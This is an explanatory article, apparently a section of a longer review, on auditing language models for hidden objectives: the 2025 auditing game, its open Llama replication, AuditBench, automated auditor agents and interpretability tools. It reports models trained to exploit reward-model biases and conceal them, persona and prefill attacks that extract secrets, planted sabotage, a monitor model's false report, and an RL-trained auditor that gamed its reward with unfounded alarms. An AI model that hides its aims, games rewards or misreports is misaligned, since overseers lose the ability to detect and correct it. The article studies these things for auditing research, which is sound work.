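Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked in the case where searching the data had failed. While the model wrote its chocolate recipe, features for reward model biases were active along with features for cooking. The researchers also switched the bias features on and off, and found that they helped cause the model to include chocolate. A search of the data can't provide such causal evidence. An auditor studying a natural quirk would most want to copy this step, because it leads from an odd response to a reason for it.

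However, the SAE had an advantage. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, its training data included the synthetic documents, so it was likely to develop features for reward model biases. Anthropic says the study does not settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

**Behavioural attacks.** The auditors learned very little by asking the model directly about its motives. They learned more by writing the start of its reply, because the concealment training had covered that situation less well.

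One technique was to have the model write as a character other than the assistant, which the red team had trained to keep the secret. In one version, the model wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of the conversation. In another, it narrated, describing the assistant from the outside. The simulated user seldom revealed the secret, although Marks told VentureBeat that it "will just totally spill the beans". The table gives the share of samples that revealed information about the biases in the original model.

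| Method | Share of samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the user's turns | 1.2% | 249 |
| No prompt at all | 2.4% | 124 |
| Model describes the assistant as a narrator | 11.4% | 25 |

The last column uses the formula for rare words from the first section. A few hundred samples take little compute, so even the weakest method could be useful to an auditor who would recognise the right answer. But having the model play the user revealed less than having it write from an empty prompt. Some of what it revealed as the user may therefore be leakage that would have happened anyway, rather than a result of getting around the assistant's secrecy.

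### How easy did the training data make it?

Anthropic wrote that data access "proved crucial". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on safety methods, also stresses how heavily the winners relied on it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that semantic search and interpretability tools were again the key to winning when Anthropic later had AI agents play the game.

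A developer that audits its own model has the training data, so access to that data was not by itself an unfair advantage. Team 4 was in roughly the same position as the outsiders who guessed at the cause of the goblins.

The game was unrealistic in what its training data contained. The documents named the biases, attributed them to reward models and described language models that exploit them. There is no known document from which OpenAI's models could have learned that a reward favoured goblins. The data behind a natural quirk usually contains at most examples of the habit, so the auditor has to infer the reason for it. Anthropic acknowledges that a small part of the data will not always explain what is wrong with a model.

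The documents probably helped the teams in a second way. In the comments on the announcement, Marks wrote that they may have made all the techniques more effective, including those that don't use the data. A model trained on many explanations of its own behaviour can state them, but one that acquired the same habits from rewards alone might have no explanation to give, whichever persona it adopts. Marks described the 2.4% leak from an empty prompt as purely a result of how the red team had trained the model, and expected a rate of about zero if the documents had been part of its original pretraining.

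Another commenter worried that much of the approach might fail if a hidden behaviour arose during reinforcement learning. The goblin habit arose that way. A fairer version of the game for natural quirks would give the teams the rollouts and their scores, but no documents explaining the scoring.

### The open replication

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not test their own methods on the original model. On 12 December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They published the model, copies of it saved after each of the three training stages, and its training data, including the original synthetic documents. The release page, auditing-agents, lists 63,300 rows in each of the two main datasets for teaching exploitation.

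| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Training to exploit biases | SFT, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Biases trained / held out | 47 / 5 | 46 / 5 |
| Revealing samples, user's turns | 1.2% | Almost none |
| Revealing samples, narrator | 11.4% | Almost none |
| Extra response to new preferences of reward models | Grew by 11 points | Grew slightly, within the margin of error |
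| Blind game with human teams | Yes | No |

To create the DPO pairs, the researchers sampled six responses to each prompt, four of them under instructions to exploit the biases. Each response scored one point for every relevant bias it exploited. For example, a recipe that includes chocolate but writes "2 eggs" instead of "2.0 eggs" gets the point for chocolate but not the one for decimals. The two highest-scoring responses became the preferred ones, and the two lowest-scoring became the rejected ones. The table omits only one bias, the supposed penalty for admitting to flaws in training, which the researchers used for the concealment stage.

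The replica exploited the held-out biases, as the original had, but a version trained only with SFT did not. SFT made that version exploit the trained biases more, but it exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter had missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the response ignored it, and that SFT taught the model to do the same. Both versions would add chocolate to a recipe, so an auditor who judged them by their most obvious quirks could easily think they had the same problem, even though only the DPO-trained replica had learned something that extended to other biases.

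The replica is also better than the original at keeping its secret. The researchers had Claude invent ways to extract a confession over several turns, then trained the replica to resist them. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even against an interrogator who already knew the secret. The two persona methods also stopped working, although the training had not targeted them. Their partial success on the original is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work against a model with stronger concealment training.

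Sheshadri and colleagues still found a trace of the biases using an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, not on the synthetic documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's reply, number 30277, fired wherever the replica exploited a bias. It fired on quirks with no subject in common (population figures, needless decimals, film recommendations and reminders to vote) and on the documents that described the biases.

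In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to machine learning. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. The researchers did not run a blind game and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team win.

### What outsiders learned from the replica

The release allowed others to check how visible the quirks are. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether a response contained misbehaviour. The replica never admitted to any in its own responses. The ordinary Llama model, which knew nothing of the biases, flagged 46.1% of the responses that exploited a bias and only 1.7% of the clean ones. Nearly half of the exploiting responses evidently looked odd enough to flag, although Dietz and colleagues argue that outsiders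 can't detect these biases from the text because the biases are fictional.

An "honest persona" is a trained set of extra weights that stays off while the replica answers and switches on afterwards to review the answer. It flagged 96.6% of the biased responses and 4.7% of the clean ones, and often named the bias. In one case it wrote that its reward model favours responses that mention countries' populations. This is the best detection result on the replica, but the persona may not be reporting the replica's motives. The replica's training included descriptions of all 52 biases, so a persona with access to that knowledge could recognise them in anyone's writing. Having it review responses by a different model with the same quirks would help to show whether it is reporting motives or recognising biases it has seen described.

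Direct questions work badly even when the answers are honest. Cooney and colleagues asked the replica and ordinary Llama a set of yes-or-no questions. The replica answered that it had a hidden objective but not a secret one, that it had not been trained to exploit reward model biases, and, falsely, that it had a secret objective to take over the world. Ordinary Llama also answered that it had a hidden objective, although nobody had given it one, so an auditor who questioned only the replica could have mistaken its answer for a real admission.

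It is also less clear that the replica has a general aim. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, tested this in *When are concealment features learned* by telling it about five new preferences and attributing them to reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers. It followed them about equally often in each case (80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of responses). The measurements were crude and could have missed a real difference. Any response with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, and there was no comparison with responses to prompts that stated no preference. But Sheshadri and colleagues' test with news articles also found little sign that the replica favours reward models over anyone else.

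The replica therefore exploits biases that it read about in training, including those held out of the second stage, but hardly favours new ones that it learns about in conversation. We would expect this from a model that had learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents. The replica could also have the intended aim but be worse than Claude at applying it to new information. It clearly has the quirks, because anyone can check for them, for example by counting the recipes that include chocolate. It is less certain that it has the intended objective, which was the answer that the auditors had to find.

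## How well do automated auditors find planted quirks?

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each game with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times and change one tool at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, released in February 2026, for this purpose.

### The 56 target models

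Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are harmless quirks, such as flattery or growing increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Others would be serious in a real product, such as writing reward functions with loopholes or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The second method resembles the one used in the 2025 game, where the model was also trained on descriptions of its own habits.

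Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, models trained on documents confessed to their quirks in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts to about 9%. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. They then trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies through SFT. They trained the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference training that uses responses individually marked as good or bad, and marked the original confessions as bad. KTO worked better, reducing confessions to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones.

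### Ten guesses per game

The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is instructed to find the quirk planted in the target, PRISM-4. The agent chats with the target, keeps a research log and writes a file on each suspected quirk, with the likely trigger, quotations and similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to ten predictions. A language model then checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent plays 16 games against every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 games.

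This scoring is generous. The agent knows there is something to find, which a developer auditing a new model does not, and it faces no penalty for wrong guesses. Ten independent guesses with a 10% chance each would win 65% of games, more than the 58% won with the best tool. If the agent made ten guesses per game with that tool and no more than one was right, about 1 guess in 17 was correct.

### Varied prompts did best

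Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary chat with 12 configurations that each added a single tool to it. The table shows nine of these 13 configurations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
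| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 2025 game included text completion (the model continues raw text), user sampling (it writes the user's next message) and prefilling (it continues a reply already begun for it). In the scaffolded versions, a separate model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the technique, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results. Petri is an open-source auditing program from Anthropic that runs its own test conversations.

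Scaffolding probably helped mainly by showing the agent more responses. Agents that had plain text completion never used it in two thirds of their games. A batch of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses. The comparison favours scaffolding somewhat, since the agent doesn't have to use its own 25,000 tokens to write the prompts.

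Variety can also reveal a trigger that an agent would be unlikely to guess. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. With scaffolded user sampling, the model repeatedly generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 games against one version of the model and 14 of 16 against another.

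All five white-box tools did worse overall than the three scaffolded tools. The white-box tools were honesty steering, steering based on prefilled replies, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which shows what the model would predict from a middle layer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with SFT against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with KTO.

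The target's training often affected the win rate more than the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, agents won 51.3% of games against document-trained models that had been trained against confession with SFT, and 22.2% against transcript-trained models that had been trained against it with KTO. Agents using scaffolded text completion won more than 80% of games against document-trained models, with either SFT or KTO. Against the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The overall ranking of tools is therefore most informative about models trained on descriptions of themselves, and a model with a natural quirk usually has not had that training.

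A tool can also score low because it is badly built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved version of honesty steering, which had the lowest score in the table. On the document-trained models, the improved version found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of games, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. That matches scaffolded text completion on those models, but the test did not include the harder transcript-trained ones.

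### When an agent misses the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output pointed towards the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

For example, one model grows peppier during a conversation. Petri's summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents who read them concluded that the model was sycophantic and missed the quirk. The evidence looks obvious to a judge who knows the answer and only has to check for a match, but an agent has to find the right description among many plausible ones, and "sycophantic" is a reasonable first guess about an enthusiastic chatbot. GradDiff's broad labels had the same weakness.

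A tool can also lead an agent to neglect methods that were working. Using only chat, agents found one model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 games. When they also had Petri's summaries, they questioned the model about a third as often and succeeded in only 37. Petri did help agents find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, raising the number of wins from 17 to 41. Its standard test scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so agents that relied on it spent much of their effort investigating suspicions unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation.

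### Are harmful behaviours harder to find?

Four of AuditBench's behaviours make a useful comparison by harm, though AuditBench doesn't sort them that way. The judgements of harm here are rough, and the results are for an agent using ordinary chat.

| | Appears in most conversations | Appears only in particular contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly harmless** | Flattery: reliably found | Praise only for Anthropic's researchers: rarely found |
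| **Worrying** | Encouraging emotional attachment: reliably found | Favouring Russia in policy discussions: often missed |

Whether an auditor finds a behaviour seems to depend more on how often it appears than on how harmful it is. An agent that finds flattery would therefore probably notice other behaviours that are equally frequent, but its success would be little evidence that it could find a rare one, harmless or not. Most of AuditBench's clearly worrying behaviours are tied to a context, such as writing a reward function or generating synthetic data, so comparing the average detection rates for harmful and harmless behaviours would confuse the effect of harm with that of rarity.

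### Training a model to report its own behaviour

A different approach is to make the model describe its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy state its behaviour when asked. When the adapter is attached to a new model built from the same base, it often makes that model describe its behaviour too.

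On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter won 59% of games, compared with 53% for the best earlier tool in the same comparison and 44% for the best white-box one. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because the revised AuditBench results give scaffolded text completion a 58.0% success rate. The open replica from the 2025 game revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, its answers never revealed that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models.

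The adapter's main weakness is that it also reports behaviours the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without any of the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to describe those behaviours anyway. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested a similar adapter on seven planted behaviours. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the behaviour, and where it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor can't tell from the reports' confident tone whether they are correct.

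Their alternative trains a new adapter for each model under audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviours and reduced the overall rate of false reports from 0.59 to 0.29. But it requires the training data, so most people outside the developer could not use it.

### False alarms

AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor flags a model with no planted behaviour, because all 56 of its models have one. In practice, this rate strongly affects how far an auditor's report can be trusted. Suppose that 1 in 20 models has a serious hidden behaviour, and an auditor flags 80% of those models and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so the chance that a flagged model had the behaviour would be only 30%. If the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of the others instead of 10%, the chance would be 81%.

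Anthropic ran a small blind test on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that had no such training (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model, correctly classified all five models within two hours. Random guessing would do this once in 32 attempts. The automated agent alone singled out only one saboteur. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations, because the benign models also behaved badly in minor ways.

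The auditor still gave the two benign models some chance of being saboteurs, partly because one of them had filed a false report while acting as a monitor, which was a real problem that nobody had planted. An auditor's finding can be correct even when it isn't the planted quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may report genuine quirks of the base model and get no credit for them.

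One way to reduce false alarms is to test each guess separately. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were based on. It also worked on a natural behaviour, a newer Qwen model's tendency to falsely claim to have run code. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could, while two behaviours it wasn't known to have stayed at zero.

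An auditor could run this test on each of an agent's ten predictions. But Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms, and they chose favourable targets. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models they screened clearly showed their planted behaviour, so some of the Qwen versions may be hard to audit simply because the behaviour was planted weakly.

### Training an auditor by reinforcement learning

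The agents described so far were general-purpose models instructed to audit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 specifically for auditing. In most of the training, a system prompt gave the target its hidden behaviour, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning a new target each time.

The first reward came from Petri's score for how concerning the target's behaviour was, and was used on ordinary production models. The second was a pass-or-fail reward on targets with planted behaviours. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, for instance by pressing the target until it confessed, or to assert conclusions that its investigation had not established. The auditor had the same problem as the chatbot with its goblins, since the reward favoured something that went along with good audits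 but wasn't the same thing.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This comparison reduces what an auditor gains by telling an alarming story. They also filled half of each training batch with targets that had no planted behaviours, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low.

Under this scheme, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, above the 68.0 of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for false-positive calibration, which measures how well an auditor avoids accusing clean targets. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing one feature of a scenario at a time to see how the target responded, instead of pushing for a confession.

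The quality score presumably rewards much the same things as the judge did during training, so the trained auditor's lead over Opus 4.6 is less surprising than it would be on an unrelated test. AuditBench is closer to an unrelated test, because its behaviours are in the weights and the agent uses different software. Rosu and Wang report that the skill transferred to AuditBench, but their announcement gives no success rate, so the trained auditor can't be compared with the tools in the table above.

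The realism scores are low for both models. A target that recognises an audit may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested the use of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases in audits for reward hacking. These resources raised the rate at which Petri's conversations passed for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The targets cheated about as often as before, so at least in this case the artificial setting had not been suppressing the cheating.

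### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe in ordinary English what a model's activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error:

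error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from examples of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. To get readable descriptions at the start, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5.

They measure success as 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two copies.

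The descriptions still contain made-up claims. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a king the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more often right than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then check by other means.

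Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and researchers studied this using descriptions of the model's internal representations. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the model represented the eventual language well before using it. It seemed to have inferred from faint clues that the user was not a native English speaker.

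This suggested that someone might have translated prompts in the SFT data into English and left the responses in the original language. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that this data caused the habit. The paper says only that the data supported the hypothesis, and it reports no retraining test. Still, this is one of the few cases where an interpretability tool led researchers from a natural quirk to a plausible cause in the data. A search for the habit alone might have missed the cause, because a Russian reply looks odd only beside its English prompt.

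The researchers also gave the tool to an agent auditing the original model from the 2025 game. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it had no knowledge of that game. Its main task was to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models.

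That is real progress on the hardest condition of the earlier game, but the success rate is still low. If the attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one correct report 72% of the time, and the auditor would then have to pick it out from the wrong ones. The result also depends on reading the right layer. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The agents did not find significantly more quirks with an autoencoder. It mainly helped them connect quirks they had already seen.

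### Few of these tests score the cause

Most of the scores in this section are for describing a behaviour, so of the five steps of an audit, these agents practise noticing and describing but hardly ever tracing or fixing. An AuditBench agent succeeds by stating that the model flatters users, and gets no extra credit for working out whether the flattery came from transcripts or documents. The introspection adapter could name 16 biases without explaining any of them. Even in the autoencoder test, a report could succeed by showing that the model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, without identifying the training examples responsible.

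AuditBench produced one complete audit by accident. After training the models, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of the agents' conversations for behaviours nobody had planted. In 20.3% of them, a target continued past the end of its reply and wrote an invented message from the user. Nearly all of these conversations involved models trained with KTO, so the researchers examined the KTO data and found that, on average, 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's response should have been.

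The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for the habit fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The drop after retraining confirmed that the data had caused the habit. This natural quirk was an easy case, with a single cause that anyone could see in the data. An investigator agent that reported it would have scored nothing, because it wasn't the planted behaviour.

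## Do planted quirks resemble the ones that training produces?

AuditBench and the 2025 auditing game tested auditors on behaviours that researchers had planted. The results apply to natural quirks only if planted quirks resemble them. There is reason to doubt that they do, because researchers usually plant a quirk by narrow fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model on data about one subject. The goblin habit, by contrast, grew during long training runs with many other aims.

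Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, describe three ways the difference could matter. Narrow data doesn't constrain the model's behaviour on other subjects, so odd side effects can appear there. The planted subject may become too salient, so that the model brings it up where it doesn't belong. The planted behaviour may also be fragile and vanish when the context changes slightly.

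When Slocum planted false facts in models for auditing tests, the models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the tests too easy. But planted and natural quirks may differ only in degree. A commenter on the post argued that every training stage after pretraining is narrow in this sense, and that commercial models show the same strange preoccupations. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is arguably an example.

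### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured how salient planted subjects are in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, and six played a game in which they kept a word secret. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

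The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens and calculated:

average difference at token j = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They then turned this difference into words in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt and checked which words the model predicted next, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests.

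The web text was unrelated to the planted subjects, but 20% to 80% of the top predicted words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. This would not be expected if each quirk were confined to its own subject. For one model with false beliefs about baking, the top word was "Culinary". When the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, adding the difference made it offer "a cozy cat coffee".

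They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. A grader marked its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the traces | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With the traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

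The tool seems to work very well, but its success may depend on the quirks being planted. Ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces. The researchers could still identify the planted subject when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so a little narrow training had obscured the effects of all the chat training. An agent that identifies planted subjects without sending a prompt might learn nothing about a natural quirk from the same comparison.

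Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

### Does mixing in other data help?

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Just 4,000 web texts weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, so some of the improvement may have come from making the quirk weaker rather than more realistic.

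*The Model Organism Lottery* separates these two explanations. Its researchers planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each one until the different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. At equal strength, mixing in the same amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Activation oracles became less accurate in two of eight comparisons, became more accurate in two, and stayed about the same in four.

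How the quirk was trained into the model mattered more. In one recipe, the researchers added the quirk to OLMo 2's preference data and repeated the original DPO stage. The oracles identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. Steering gave similarly low results, though the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. Quirks distilled from a DPO-trained teacher into a different base model were even harder to identify, with a success rate of 6.0%.

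This is the best evidence for the worry, because repeating the DPO stage with altered data comes closest to how a natural quirk arises. But the models had only about a billion weights, and the researchers still chose each quirk and wrote or selected data for it. A more direct test would compare a planted quirk with a natural one that appears equally often in the same model.

### Are planted models "fried"?

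In June 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment raised a different objection in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, that planting a behaviour damages the rest of the model. It tested AuditBench models, models trained to play strong characters, and models trained on harmful advice. It measured general knowledge, instruction following, needless refusals and how well each model predicted web text. It also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1.

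Most models kept their general knowledge, but almost all had less coherent preferences than their originals, and many followed instructions less well. None stayed close to its original on every measure. One AuditBench model, a version of Qwen3-14B that defers to users who are wrong, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Arcadia Alignment ran the Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models without the system prompt that tells them they are PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 responses still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection to the question, and about half of those also described the model's secret quirk as documented fact. That works out to about 3% of all responses revealing the quirk when the question had nothing to do with it. An auditor reading 100 independent responses would have about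 a 96% chance of seeing at least one that did this.

Replies to the post disputed some of this evidence. An AuditBench author explained that the Qwen models had been trained with a new chat format with no place for reasoning, which probably caused the reasoning failures, and that the main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought it fairer to call the quirks "more salient than would be ideal" for testing auditors. Their salience would matter less in research on extreme characters, where the behaviour is supposed to be obvious.

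For AuditBench, the data support the commenter's description better than the word "fried". Sheshadri and colleagues found that three retrained Llama models kept 95.4% of the original's instruction-following performance on average, although they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts about PRISM-4. But neither reply explains away the leaks. The leaks also fit AuditBench's own results, in which having the Llama models continue raw text worked far better on document-trained models than on transcript-trained ones. In the comments, independent researchers reported a tool that searches for leaked training data and finds the planted behaviour in 73% of AuditBench games, more than any tool in the original study.

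Other models with planted quirks do show damage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's. A judge shown samples of mathematical reasoning could tell theirs from the original model's roughly 77% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Retraining the models on the same rules with DPO restored much of what they had lost, so the damage came from the original training method, not from having a hidden rule. None of the 11 earlier projects that the paper reviewed had fully measured chat quality.

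Damage to a model may make an auditing tool look either better or worse than it is, though the evidence is only correlational. Across 19 versions of the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among models that Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions, those with a racial bias revealed more if they had kept more medical skill, while those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more chat quality.

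Mixing in chat data did not repair the medical models. In all six comparisons, it made their reasoning easier to tell from the original's, because they picked up the style of the added data. Moving the weights part of the way back towards the original worked better:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

One model's bias about patients' age was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and became too weak only at q = 0.6 or below. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy recovered and its reasoning became more natural again.

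### Censored models as a natural target

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying a behaviour they did not plant, if it has an answer to check against. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses political censorship in Chinese models. This censorship comes from a developer's real training, though it isn't a quirk, because it is neither harmless nor accidental. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

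The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers collected the facts by sampling 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a second model confirmed. They then measured how many facts each technique got a censored model to reveal in ten attempts. The smaller of two Qwen models revealed 26% of the facts without any technique and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, none of which concerned the censored subjects. No technique removed all the falsehoods.

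Some results differ from those on planted behaviours. Having the model write the user's messages was among the best techniques on AuditBench when a second model supplied varied prompts. On both Qwen models, however, it produced less honest answers than ordinary questions did. The larger one usually finished the user's message and then gave another censored reply. AuditBench's models had revealed their quirks by writing messages from users like those in their fine-tuning data, and a model with broader training may have no such narrow set of users to imitate. A technique's success on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it will work on natural ones.

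The answer key is an imperfect record of what the model knows, because a model that never mentions a fact may be withholding it or may never have learned it. The key also doesn't identify which training data taught the model to censor, and outsiders can't search for that data because Alibaba has not released it.

### Retraining in place of a known answer

Open models with published data let researchers study quirks that nobody planted. OLMo 2, for example, tends to comply with harmful requests that include a word limit, and Goodfire describes this as a more realistic test than deliberately poisoned data. Anyone can search the preference pairs and retrain the model, but there is no answer key showing which pairs caused the behavior.

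| | Planted quirk | Natural quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Yes, for what the researchers meant to plant | Rarely |
| Realism | Depends heavily on the recipe | High, at least for that model |
| Strength | Adjustable, often high | Often rare or tied to a context |
| Number of causes | Usually one | Often several, from different training stages |
| Who can study it | Anyone, if the researchers release the model and data | Anyone can study the behaviour, but tracing it takes the training data or rewards |

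A natural quirk has no answer key, so researchers have to check an auditor's findings by retraining the model. When Goodfire removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained, 37% of the harmful responses remained unexplained, so nobody knows what a perfect auditor would have scored.

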